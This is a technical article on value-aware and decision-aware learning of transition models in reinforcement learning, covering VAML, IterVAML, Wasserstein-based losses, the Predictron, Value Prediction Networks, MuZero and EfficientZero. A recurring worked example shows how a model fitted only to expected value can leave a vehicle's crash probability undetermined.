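# Value-equivalent and decision-aware learning of transition models

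## Transition models, value functions and the question of unfitted properties

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards how to act. Some agents use a learned transition model, which approximates the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The agent can use this model to predict the likely consequences of an action before taking it. Developers have usually trained transition models to predict the next state as accurately as possible, regardless of how the predictions will be used. Since 2017, some researchers have instead trained them to be accurate only about what a decision depends on, above all the value of the next state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. This approach is called decision-aware learning, and its best-known product is MuZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and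 Atari games.

A model trained this way can predict value exactly while getting much else wrong. Suppose a vehicle's action leads to state A (value 10) with probability 0.5, state B (value 5) with probability 0.4, and a crash (value 0) with probability 0.1. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.

Now look for other models that also give 7. Their three probabilities must sum to 1, and 10P(A) + 5P(B) must equal 7. Two equations in three unknowns leave one number free:

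P(B) = 1.4 − 2P(A)  and  P(crash) = P(A) − 0.4.

Since no probability can be negative, P(A) can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and the crash probability anywhere between 0 and 0.3.

| Model | P(A) | P(B) | P(crash) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crashes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 |
| True probabilities | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Crashes doubled | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Crashes tripled | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 7 |

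The four models in the table are interchangeable for a planner that ranks actions by expected value, but not for a fleet operator. If ten vehicles each take the action once, the true chance of at least one crash is about 65%, while estimates from the models range from 0 to 97%.

A crash should arguably have a much worse value than 0. If its value is −100, the true expected value becomes −3, and the models that also give −3 have crash probabilities between 0.076 and 0.118. This range is much narrower because the value now mostly measures crashes, but matching the value still doesn't determine the exact crash probability.

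### The basic definitions

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) writes as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), a transition kernel p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the example, suppose A gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, B gives 0.5, and a crashed vehicle receives 0.

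A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might brake with probability 0.8 and swerve with probability 0.2. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. *General Value Function Networks* (2018) interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at any given step. A discount factor of 0.9 then corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps.

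The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state:

v_π(s) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ].

With γ = 0.9, state A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and state B is worth 5, the values used in the example.

Computing such sums directly is awkward, so most algorithms use the Bellman operator. This takes any function v of the state and returns an updated one, adding the immediate reward to the discounted average of v over the next states:

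(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

Repeating the update converges to the value function from any starting point. For state A, starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. For the state in which the vehicle chooses its action, which has no immediate reward, the update gives 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. All four models in the table also give 6.3, because the transition probabilities affect the update only through the average of v. Grimm and colleagues call models value equivalent when they agree in this way for a chosen set of policies and functions.

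In practice nobody hands the agent p. It has to estimate a model p̂ from recorded transitions, and the standard method is maximum likelihood: choose the p̂ that makes the observed transitions as probable as possible. If a hundred trials of the action end in A fifty times, in B forty times and in a crash ten times, the maximum-likelihood model has probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With unlimited data the method amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model,

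D(p ‖ p̂) = Σₛ′ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ),

averaged over the states and actions in the data. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the model with doubled crashes it is 0.117 (in natural logarithms). For the models with no crashes and with tripled crashes it is infinite, because each gives probability zero to something that really happens. A value-aware loss, which penalises only the error in the expected value of the next state, is zero for all four.

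Often the agent does not observe the state at all, only camera images or other sensor readings. A latent model deals with this by compressing the observations into an internal vector and predicting the next vector instead of the next image. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define it by two functions, an encoder h and a dynamics function f:

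zₜ = h(observations up to t, earlier actions),  ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ).

One test case is a pendulum. Three numbers describe its state, while a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of it contains 12,288. The information the encoder keeps depends on the training loss, so a latent model can lose information about a crash before it predicts anything.

### Safety properties as value functions

Value and safety are closely related mathematically. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) separates the dynamics of an environment from the question posed about it, and lets each question have its own reward function and discounting rule. One of its examples is the probability that a taxi hits a wall under a given policy. The discount drops to zero at any move that leaves the taxi where it was, which ends the sum. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the established name for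 the result, "general value function". It is the ordinary value formula with any signal of interest in place of reward.

Expected cost is the simplest case. Replacing r with a cost c(s, a), say 1 for each instance of hard braking, turns the value function into the expected discounted number of those instances.

A reach probability is the probability that a policy ever enters a given set of states, such as crashes, within a horizon. Summing visits to the set would overcount, because a vehicle that stays in the crash set would be counted at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) avoids this with a flag that starts at 1 and drops to 0 after the first entry into the unsafe set. The cost at each step is the flag multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 inside the unsafe set and 0 outside it. The total cost along a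 trajectory is then 1 if the vehicle ever enters the set and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the reach probability. Huh and Yang's function has its own Bellman operator, with this cost in place of the reward.

For a fixed horizon there is an equivalent recursion. Let u₀(s) be 1 if s is a crash and 0 otherwise. Then

uₖ₊₁(s) = 1 if s is a crash, and otherwise Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) uₖ(s′),

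and uₖ(s) is the probability of a crash within k steps. A vehicle that runs a crash risk of 0.1 at every step, and otherwise stays where it is, has reach probabilities of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 for one, two and three steps. *EigenSafe* (2025) computes the complementary quantity, the probability of remaining safe for t steps, by applying one operator t times to the indicator of the safe set. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (2021) puts the parallel most compactly. Its value function and its safety function differ in the one-step vector that goes into the calculation: the reward in one case, the chance of entering the forbidden set at the next step in the other.

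Over unlimited time, the vehicle in the last example crashes with probability 1, as does any vehicle with a constant risk, however small, so the crash probability no longer separates good policies from bad ones. Discounting avoids this problem but changes the quantity. With γ = 0.9, a crash twenty steps away counts only 0.12 times as much as an immediate one. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, instead add a target and learn the probability that a robot reaches it before violating a constraint. They assume that one or the other eventually happens, since otherwise their undiscounted recursion may have several solutions. They learn the probability directly from simulated transitions under a fixed policy, without a transition model, on systems as complex as a simulated hopping robot. This is an alternative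 to learning a model when the policy will not change, but a planner can use a model to evaluate policies that nobody has yet run.

So "accurate for value" always means accurate for a particular function or set of functions. In the three-outcome example, the reward value is the function (10, 5, 0) on the states A, B and crash, and the crash probability is the average of the function (0, 0, 1). A model fitted only to the average of the first function can predict any crash probability from 0 to 0.3. A quantity is a fitted property if training on the loss made the model predict it correctly, and an unfitted property otherwise. If the loss had covered both functions, the crash probability would be a fitted property, and in this example only the true model would fit both averages.

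The ambiguity extends beyond vehicles and cases with three outcomes. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward at one goal. The best achievable value of a cell depends only on its distance from the goal, so the values cannot show which of two equally distant cells an action leads to.

### Reasons to fit less than the whole model

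Fitting the whole distribution would be enough if the fit were perfect, because every average would then be correct, for rewards and crashes alike. But the fit is rarely perfect. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of decision-aware methods, points out that in complex environments the error may not fall to zero even with infinite data, since the model may be too small or have the wrong form.

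Now suppose the model in the example is too crude to distinguish B from a crash and must give them equal probabilities. Maximum likelihood gives 0.5 for A and 0.25 for each of the others, with an expected value of 6.25. Fitting the value instead gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with an expected value of exactly 7. Neither method recovers the true crash probability of 0.1. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, the maximum-likelihood model in a restricted class may give the wrong values even when another model in the class gives the right ones.

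The standard theoretical defence of maximum likelihood is also weaker than it looks. Wei and colleagues cite a bound on the error in a policy's total reward that grows with the square root of the model's average divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, and the same policy that collected the data, a small average divergence of 0.01 permits an error of up to 12.7, although the total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 10. Typical errors may be much smaller than this worst case, but the bound provides little reassurance about an imperfect model.

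An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities, while the expected next value of one function comes to 400 numbers, which are easier to estimate from limited data. Rare events are difficult for both approaches. If a crash has probability 0.001, a thousand trials will contain no crash about 37% of the time.

A model may also learn irrelevant detail. Murphy describes how an image-predicting model of limited capacity may reduce its average error most by reproducing the background while losing a small moving object that matters far more for control. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) reports a controlled test of this idea in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Only six of the twelve numbers describing the state are relevant to the task. With noise added to a perfect model's predictions of the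 six irrelevant numbers, the planner succeeded 97% of the time, the same as without noise. Noise on the six relevant numbers, with almost the same total error, cut success to 37%.

This is a clear case for ignoring irrelevant properties, but the same experiments show its limits. Wang and colleagues trained one network on the relevant numbers alone. Its predictions drifted away from its training data, and it succeeded only 4% of the time, against 75% for a network trained on everything equally. They also changed the task so that a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise on that colour had scored 97% on the first task. The same model scored 82% on the second, and in one illustrated run the agent walked into the hazard.

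Good performance on the original task does not reveal this problem. Across 30 simulated control tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found no significant correlation (−0.11) between reward and the accuracy of multi-step latent predictions in TD-MPC2, an agent whose latent model learns partly by predicting reward and value. In two simpler tasks with image inputs, they removed the parts of the agent that predict reward, value and actions, and planned with the latent dynamics alone. Reward dropped sharply, so those parts had been making up for poor dynamics.

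There are good reasons to train a model for one purpose, but people will also want to use it for others, such as checking a new policy, planning for a changed task or estimating a risk that the reward barely reflects. When training has made a model accurate for one quantity, how far can users trust its estimate of a quantity that training left out, such as the probability of a crash?

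## Value-aware model learning, 2017 to 2018

Before 2017, researchers who built agents with learned models usually fitted a transition model by maximum likelihood, then passed it to a planner, an algorithm that takes a model and returns a policy. The model class is the set of models the fitting procedure can choose from, and it is misspecified if it doesn't include the true transition probabilities. In that case this approach can work poorly, because maximum likelihood ignores how much each error in the model worsens the planner's policy.

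Joshua Joseph and colleagues addressed this problem in 2013. They chose the model whose policy earned the most reward, even if another model predicted better. But scoring a model this way requires planning with it first, which takes a lot of computation. As a compromise, the value-aware losses of 2017 and 2018 score a model by the expected next values that a planner would compute from it.

### Why maximum likelihood is safe but loose

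A planner that uses the Bellman operator needs the model only to average some function v over the next states. For a single state and action, two standard inequalities limit the error in that average:

|Σₛ′ (p(s′) − p̂(s′)) v(s′)| ≤ max|v| · Σₛ′ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ max|v| · √(2 D(p ‖ p̂)).

The first step, Hölder's inequality, replaces every v(s′) with the largest absolute value of v and sums the absolute errors in the probabilities. This sum is the L1 distance between the two distributions. The second step, Pinsker's inequality, bounds the L1 distance by the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018) use the two steps in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* to justify maximum likelihood, which minimises this divergence on the data.

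Maximum likelihood is a safe target because the limit holds for every bounded function at once, so nobody has to decide in advance whether v will be a reward value, a cost or an indicator of crashes. In the three-outcome example, the true probabilities of A, B and a crash are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The model (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), called the correct-risk model because it has the right crash probability, has a divergence of 0.022. Any model with a divergence no larger than that must have a crash probability between 0.049 and 0.175, whereas a model fitted only to the expected value can have any crash probability from 0 to 0.3.

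This protection is weaker for rare events. If the true crash probability were 0.001, a divergence of 0.022 would allow estimates from nearly zero up to 0.026, which is 26 times the true value.

The limit is also loose. The correct-risk model gives an expected value of 6.5 instead of 7, an error of 0.5, while the limit is 2 when computed from the L1 distance and 2.1 when computed from the divergence. Some of the slack comes from where zero is set on the value scale. Subtracting 5 from all three values halves both limits but leaves the error at 0.5. Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* gives the extreme case in which v is the same in every state. Any model then predicts the average of v perfectly, however large the divergence, but maximum likelihood would still use data and model capacity to reduce that divergence.

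### The worst-case loss of 2017

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called the standard approach "an overkill" and proposed value-aware model learning (VAML), which directly penalises the error in the average value of the next state. VAML assumes a planner that computes Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and sets v(s) to the largest Q(s, a) over the actions.

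The difficulty is that the planner's v depends on the model, so nobody knows v when the fitting starts. VAML deals with this by preparing for the worst function in a class F that contains all the value functions the planner might produce:

L(p̂) = Σₛ,ₐ ν(s, a) · sup over v in F of | Σₛ′ [p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)] v(s′) |².

The expression between the bars is the model's error in the expected next value for one state, one action and one function v. Squaring it removes the sign and gives large errors more weight. The supremum ("sup") is the largest squared error that any function in F produces. The weight ν(s, a) is the share of the data from that state-action pair, so errors in rarely recorded pairs count for little. Because the supremum is inside the sum, the function that produces the largest error can differ from one pair to another.

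In practice the true p is unknown, so the algorithm compares v at each observed next state with the model's average of v.

F determines what the model must predict accurately. If F contains only constant functions, the loss is zero for every model. If F contains every function between −10 and 10, the supremum is (10d)², where d is the L1 distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, and only the true model has zero loss.

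Linear classes are a practical choice between these extremes. Suppose each function in F is a weighted sum of features φ(s), with a weight vector w of length at most B. The worst w points in the direction of the error in the expected features, so the supremum becomes

B² · ‖ Σₛ′ p(s′) φ(s′) − Σₛ′ p̂(s′) φ(s′) ‖².

A model with zero loss therefore correctly predicts the average of every feature and of any weighted sum of features. If one feature indicates whether a crash occurs, the model gets the one-step crash probability right. That probability can be wrong even at zero loss if no weighted sum of the features reproduces the crash indicator. For linear classes, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski derived a formula for the gradient of the loss, which an algorithm needs in order to minimise the loss. The formula applies to models from the exponential family, which includes Gaussian distributions.

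They also proved an upper bound on the loss of the fitted model. The bound combines the error of the best model in the class with an estimation error that grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks with the number of samples n. According to Farahmand, the estimation error falls in proportion to n^(−1/2), so a hundred times as much data cuts it by a factor of ten.

The method had little experimental support. Farahmand and colleagues compared it with maximum likelihood "on a simple problem", and Asadi and colleagues describe the result as an improvement. Farahmand's later teaching slides, *Model-based RL & Decision-Aware Model Learning*, illustrate the comparison with two small domains. In the first, the models are Gaussian, while the domain has Gaussian or exponential distributions. In the second, the model of a random walk treats groups of states as single states. Farahmand concludes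 that the choice of loss matters when the model class can't represent the world exactly.

### Smooth value functions and the Wasserstein distance

Asadi and colleagues studied the case where F contains all sufficiently smooth functions. A function f is Lipschitz with constant C if its values at any two states differ by at most C times the distance between the states. The Wasserstein distance W(p, p̂) between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the probability moved multiplied by the distance it travels.

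A classical theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, connects the two ideas. W(p, p̂) equals the largest difference between the averages of f under p and under p̂, over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1. So if F consists of all functions with constant at most C, the VAML loss for one state and action is exactly

(C · W(p, p̂))².

Minimising this loss is the same as minimising the Wasserstein distance. To connect the result to planning, Asadi and colleagues proved that value iteration, the standard method of repeating the Bellman update, produces a value function with a Lipschitz constant of at most

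C = K_R / (1 − γK_T), provided that γK_T < 1.

K_R limits how fast the reward changes between nearby states. K_T limits the distance between two next-state distributions, relative to the distance between the states they start from. With γ = 0.9 and K_T = 1, C is ten times K_R. If small differences grow by 20% at each step, K_T is 1.2 and γK_T is 1.08, which is above 1, so the theorem gives no bound. Many crashes involve this sensitivity, since a slightly different steering angle can turn a near miss into a collision.

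Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, note that the KL divergence may be undefined when two distributions barely overlap, whereas a transport distance such as the Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart they are. They add that the Wasserstein distance is equivalent to the value-aware error only for the full class of Lipschitz functions. For a smaller class, it gives only an upper bound on that error.

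A small Wasserstein distance still does not guarantee an accurate crash probability. Suppose a vehicle always stops one centimetre short of a wall, and a model predicts that it always just touches the wall. The Wasserstein distance is one centimetre, but the true crash probability is 0 and the model's is 1. The crash indicator jumps at the wall, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The model's average would be close to the true one for a function that changes gradually, such as a penalty that rises slowly as the vehicle approaches the wall.

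### Iterative VAML

For most function classes, finding the model with the smallest worst-case error is a hard optimisation problem. Farahmand's 2018 paper avoids it by using the way value iteration works. Value iteration computes a sequence of functions v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, each from the one before. To compute the next function, the planner needs a model that averages only the current one correctly. Iterative VAML, or IterVAML, therefore drops the supremum and refits the model each time the value estimate changes. Iteration k has four steps:

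1. Run the current policy and add the new transitions to the data.
2. Fit a model p̂ₖ₊₁ by minimising the average of ( vₖ(s′ᵢ) − Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | sᵢ, aᵢ) vₖ(s′) )² over the recorded transitions (sᵢ, aᵢ, s′ᵢ).
3. Use this model to compute r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p̂ₖ₊₁(s′ | s, a) vₖ(s′) for the recorded states and actions, and fit Qₖ₊₁ to the results by regression.
4. Set vₖ₊₁(s) to the largest Qₖ₊₁(s, a), and let the new policy choose the action that attains it.

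If the reward function is unknown, the algorithm fits that as well.

Step 2 compares the model's average with one observed outcome, which is noisy. With plenty of data, this noise adds the same amount to every model's loss, so it doesn't change which model has the lowest loss. In the three-outcome example, the values 10, 5 and 0 have a variance of 11, so the correct-risk model has a loss of 11.25 and a model with the right expected value has a loss of 11. This argument requires the exact average under the model. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that estimating that average from the model's own random samples can bias the fit.

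Farahmand proved two main results about the algorithm. One covers a single fit, for a fixed function v:

‖(p̂ − p)v‖² ≤ min over p′ in the class of ‖(p′ − p)v‖² + constant · n^(−1/(1+α)).

Here ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square error over the states and actions in the data. The bound holds with high probability, and its constant depends on the largest possible value, the size of the model class and the confidence required. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for richer classes. With unlimited data the second term disappears, and the fitted model predicts this v as well as any model in the class. A hundred times as much data cuts the second term by a factor of nearly 100 when α is close to 0, and by about 10 when it is close to 1. The proof assumes independent samples and a fresh dataset for each iteration, but the algorithm reuses old data.

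The other result shows how errors accumulate over K iterations. Let eₖ be the model's error in the expected value of vₖ, and let εₖ be the regression error in step 3. Then

average shortfall of the final policy ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² · [ C̄ · maxₖ( ‖εₖ‖ + γ‖eₖ‖ ) + 2γᴷ R_max ].

The final policy's value falls short of the best achievable value by at most a multiple of the worst error in any iteration, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the iterations continue. R_max is the largest expected reward. C̄ measures how much more often future policies could visit some state-action pairs than those pairs appear in the data. It is at least 1, and it is infinite if those policies can reach pairs that the data never covers.

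With γ = 0.9, the factor in front is 180. If coverage is ideal (C̄ = 1), the regression is perfect, and the model's error is 0.01 in every iteration, the bound after 100 iterations is about 1.6, for rewards between 0 and 1 and total rewards of at most 10. An error of 0.1 would give a bound of 16, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum total reward.

This bound depends on the model only through its errors on v₀, v₁ and the later value estimates. It does not include the model's error on the crash indicator, so the final policy can be close to optimal even if the model's crash probability is badly wrong.

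In the three-outcome example, even fitting a whole sequence of functions doesn't determine the true probabilities. The successive estimates for A, B and a crash are (1, 0.5, 0), (1.9, 0.95, 0), (2.71, 1.355, 0) and so on. They are all multiples of (10, 5, 0), so any model that fits one fits them all, and the crash probability stays undetermined.

If B's rewards arrived later than A's, the estimates would no longer be multiples of each other, and only the true model could fit all of them. IterVAML doesn't need one model to fit them all, because each refit has to match only the current estimate, as closely as the model class allows. The original VAML is meant to find a single model that is good for every function in F, which is harder to find but better suited to reuse. Neither of Farahmand's results guarantees that the last IterVAML model can be reused to evaluate a different reward accurately.

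Farahmand's paper leaves experiments to future work. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tried to explain why value-aware losses had not produced the gains the theory suggested. Seven years after Farahmand's paper, Voelcker and colleagues still described IterVAML as uncommon in empirical work.

### Two models compared

Comparing the correct-risk model with the no-crash model (0.4, 0.6, 0) shows most clearly how the losses differ. The no-crash model has the right expected value but gives a crash zero probability. The table lists each model's KL divergence and, for several choices of F, its largest error in expected value before squaring. For the Lipschitz class, A, B and the crash lie at 10, 5 and 0 on a line.

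| Measure of error | Correct-risk model (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | No-crash model (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.022 | infinite |
| Reward value (10, 5, 0) only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward value and crash indicator (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reward value with crashes at −100 | 0.5 | 10 |
| All functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All functions between −10 and 10 | 2 | 4 |

Maximum likelihood selects the correct-risk model, and IterVAML selects the no-crash model. VAML can select either, depending on F. With the Lipschitz class, it selects the correct-risk model, because correcting that model requires moving only 0.1 of probability from B to A. Correcting the no-crash model takes twice the work, since it requires moving 0.1 from B to A and another 0.1 from B to the crash.

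Adding the crash indicator to F does not change VAML's preference, because the loss depends only on the largest error. Errors in reward value reach 10 here, while an error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the value error determines the loss. Multiplying the indicator by anything above 5 reverses the preference, and setting the value of a crash to −100 has a similar effect. Developers who want a value-aware model to be accurate about crashes therefore have to decide how much weight to give them, as well as whether to include them.

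Although the no-crash model has infinite divergence, maximum likelihood would not always reject it. With 20 recorded trials, there is a 12% chance that the data contain no crash, in which case maximum likelihood would also set the crash probability to zero.

The correct-risk model can lead a planner to choose the wrong action. It values the risky action at 6.5, although the true value is 7.0. If another action is worth 6.8, a planner using this model would choose that one and lose 0.2 in expected value each time. A planner using the no-crash model would choose correctly, but a fleet operator who used that model to estimate risk would expect no crashes from an action that causes a crash in one of every ten attempts.

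## MuZero and latent models trained on reward, value and policy, 2017 to 2020

The value-aware losses came with proofs but few experiments. In the same years, other researchers reached a similar idea through engineering. They placed a latent model inside a neural network that outputs values, and trained the whole network on the errors in its outputs. Such a model becomes accurate only where accuracy improves those outputs. MuZero works this way, but most of its successors add another loss because the output errors alone provided too little training signal for the model.

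### The Predictron and Value Prediction Networks

Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, described a network that encodes its input as a latent vector and then applies a learned model to it several times. Each application gives a new vector, a reward and a discount. After two steps, the network's estimate of the total reward is

g = r₁ + γ₁( r₂ + γ₂v₂ ),

where v₂ is the value of the last vector. Training moves g towards the total reward observed in the environment. The individual terms can be anything that adds up correctly, and an internal step need not last one real time step. When the network predicted paths through random mazes, it often covered several moves in a single step.

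The Predictron has no actions, so it can evaluate a process but can't choose between alternatives. It can, however, learn many value functions at once. In a simulated game of pool it learned 280, covering 14 events for each of four balls at five discount factors. The events included collisions with other balls, so the model was trained to predict collisions. Silver and colleagues suggested that such signals could cover anything an agent might care about, including staying alive, but MuZero later learned a value function only for reward.

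*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions. Each step of its model corresponds to a real choice by the agent, and the loss compares the predicted reward and value with targets from the recorded trajectory. The paper compares this model with a network that plans by predicting the next observation, in a maze game where the agent has 20 steps to collect goals. When the goals stood still, average rewards were nearly equal, at 9.29 for the value-based model and 9.30 for the observation-based one. When the environment was partly random and the goals moved, the value-based model scored 8.11 and the observation-based one scored 7.55, about the same as always heading for the nearest goal (7.58).

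Oh and colleagues attribute the gap to how a deterministic network handles chance. If a goal may move left or right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is a blurred picture with half a goal in each place. The value of that picture differs from the average value of the two real ones. The value-based model avoids this problem because it is trained directly on value. A model that could represent several possible next pictures would avoid it too, so the experiment isn't evidence against predicting observations in general.

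### MuZero's model and its loss

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, combined a model of this kind with the tree search of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that needs the rules of the game. *Nature* published the work in 2020. MuZero receives no rules. It has three functions, all neural networks:

- The representation function h encodes past observations as a latent vector: z⁰ = h(observations up to t).
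- The dynamics function g takes a latent vector and an action, and returns a reward and the next latent vector: rᵏ, zᵏ = g(zᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f returns a policy and a value for a latent vector: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(zᵏ).

The superscript k counts imagined steps from the present. In Go, h takes the last 8 board positions as input, and in Atari games it takes the last 32 screen images and actions.

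Training starts from a recorded sequence of play. The procedure encodes only the first observation, then applies g five times, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. It compares the predictions at each step k with targets from the same moment in the recording:

loss = Σₖ [ ℓ_r(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓ_v(yₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓ_p(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖².

The three ℓ terms measure the errors in reward, value and policy, and the last term penalizes large network weights θ. The model applies g five times in a chain, so an error in the value at step five also changes how the network learns to encode the first observation.

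The targets come from different places. The reward target u is simply the reward that the environment gave. The policy target π comes from the tree search. The value target y is the final result in board games: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target adds up ten observed rewards and then relies on the search's own estimate ν of everything later:

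yₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀.

MuZero uses a discount factor of 0.997 for Atari, so γ¹⁰ is 0.97. If rewards arrive at a constant rate, the ten observed rewards make up only 3% of the value target, and the agent's own earlier estimate makes up the other 97%. Training gradually corrects these estimates as observed rewards propagate back through the targets.

No term in the loss compares a predicted latent vector with a real observation or with anything computed from one. The latent vector does not have to match the true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the image. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model has much less information to maintain.

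In the three-outcome example, MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so the risky action leads to a single latent vector, from which the model is trained to predict a value of 7. The vector doesn't have to contain the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Another action that leads with certainty to a state worth 7 could produce the same vector, as long as the later rewards, values and policies also match. MuZero doesn't output the crash probability. A developer could train a classifier to predict it from the latent vector, but the loss doesn't ensure that the vector contains this information. Grimm and colleagues later gave the loss a theoretical justification with respect to values by linking it to proper value equivalence, in which the model and the environment give the same value function for every policy in a chosen set.

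### Tree search and the training loop

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree whose nodes are latent vectors and whose branches are actions. Each simulation starts at the present position and follows the action with the highest score at every node:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)) · [ c₁ + log( (N + c₂ + 1) / c₂ ) ].

Q(a) is the average return found so far after action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the action's probability under the predicted policy. N(a) is the number of earlier visits to the action, and N is the total number of visits to all actions at the node. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so the bracketed term stays close to 1.25 in a search of normal size.

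Suppose action A has Q = 0.6, P = 0.2 and 10 visits, while action B has Q = 0.5, P = 0.8 and 5 visits. Their scores are 0.69 and 1.15, so the search selects B because the policy assigns it a higher probability. If B's Q is still 0.5 when it reaches 39 visits, the scores are 0.76 for A and 0.68 for B, and the search selects A. The policy therefore has more influence on the early simulations, and the average returns, Q, matter more as visits accumulate.

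When a simulation reaches an untried action, the search calls g and f once each to create a new node. It then adds the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new node, and updates the averages Q on the way back. The search runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

During training, MuZero chooses each real action with a probability that depends on the search's visit counts. The same counts become the policy target π, and in Atari the value found by the search is also used in the value target. The search usually improves on the network's initial estimates, so training the network towards the search results gives the next search a better starting point. A variant called Reanalyze searches old games again with the latest network to produce fresh targets.

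This loop also keeps the search away from parts of the model that training never tested. AlphaZero uses the rules to exclude illegal moves throughout the tree, whereas MuZero excludes them only at the root. Deeper in the tree, g returns a latent vector even for an illegal move. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that this causes no trouble, because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in its data. Anyone who uses the model to evaluate a different policy loses that protection, since the new policy may favour those actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) measured this problem.

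### The original results

In 2019 MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a somewhat smaller network per position. On 57 Atari games it set a new record, with a median score of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. It beat R2D2, the previous best agent, in 42 of the games. The version with Reanalyze reached a median of 731% with one hundredth of the data. MuZero failed completely at some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare and it scored 0.

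These scores measure how good an agent's decisions are on the task it trained for. They are weak evidence of the model's own quality, because a good policy network can make up for a poor model. In Atari, MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without looking ahead.

An experiment in Go provides better evidence about the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training, and compared it with AlphaZero, which uses a perfect simulator. MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero at every time limit. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulations, presumably because the model was less accurate there. The Go result shows that a model trained on value, policy and the result of the game can support planning far beyond the five steps it was trained on, at least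 in a deterministic game with a huge amount of self-play, but the experiment tested the model only on the task it was trained for.

### Why researchers added a consistency loss

MuZero did badly with less data. Its median score was 22.7% on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows about two hours of play in each of 26 games. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, argued that MuZero's three losses give too weak a signal to learn a model from. A reward is a single number and is often zero, value targets are noisy, and policy targets depend on a search that uses the unfinished model.

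Their system, EfficientZero, therefore adds a consistency loss. The dynamics function predicts the next latent vector, and the system encodes the real next observation for comparison. Both vectors pass through a further small network, and the loss penalises the difference between the outputs. EfficientZero applies this loss at each of five steps. The target has at least a few hundred numbers, so each recorded transition gives the model much more training signal than a reward does.

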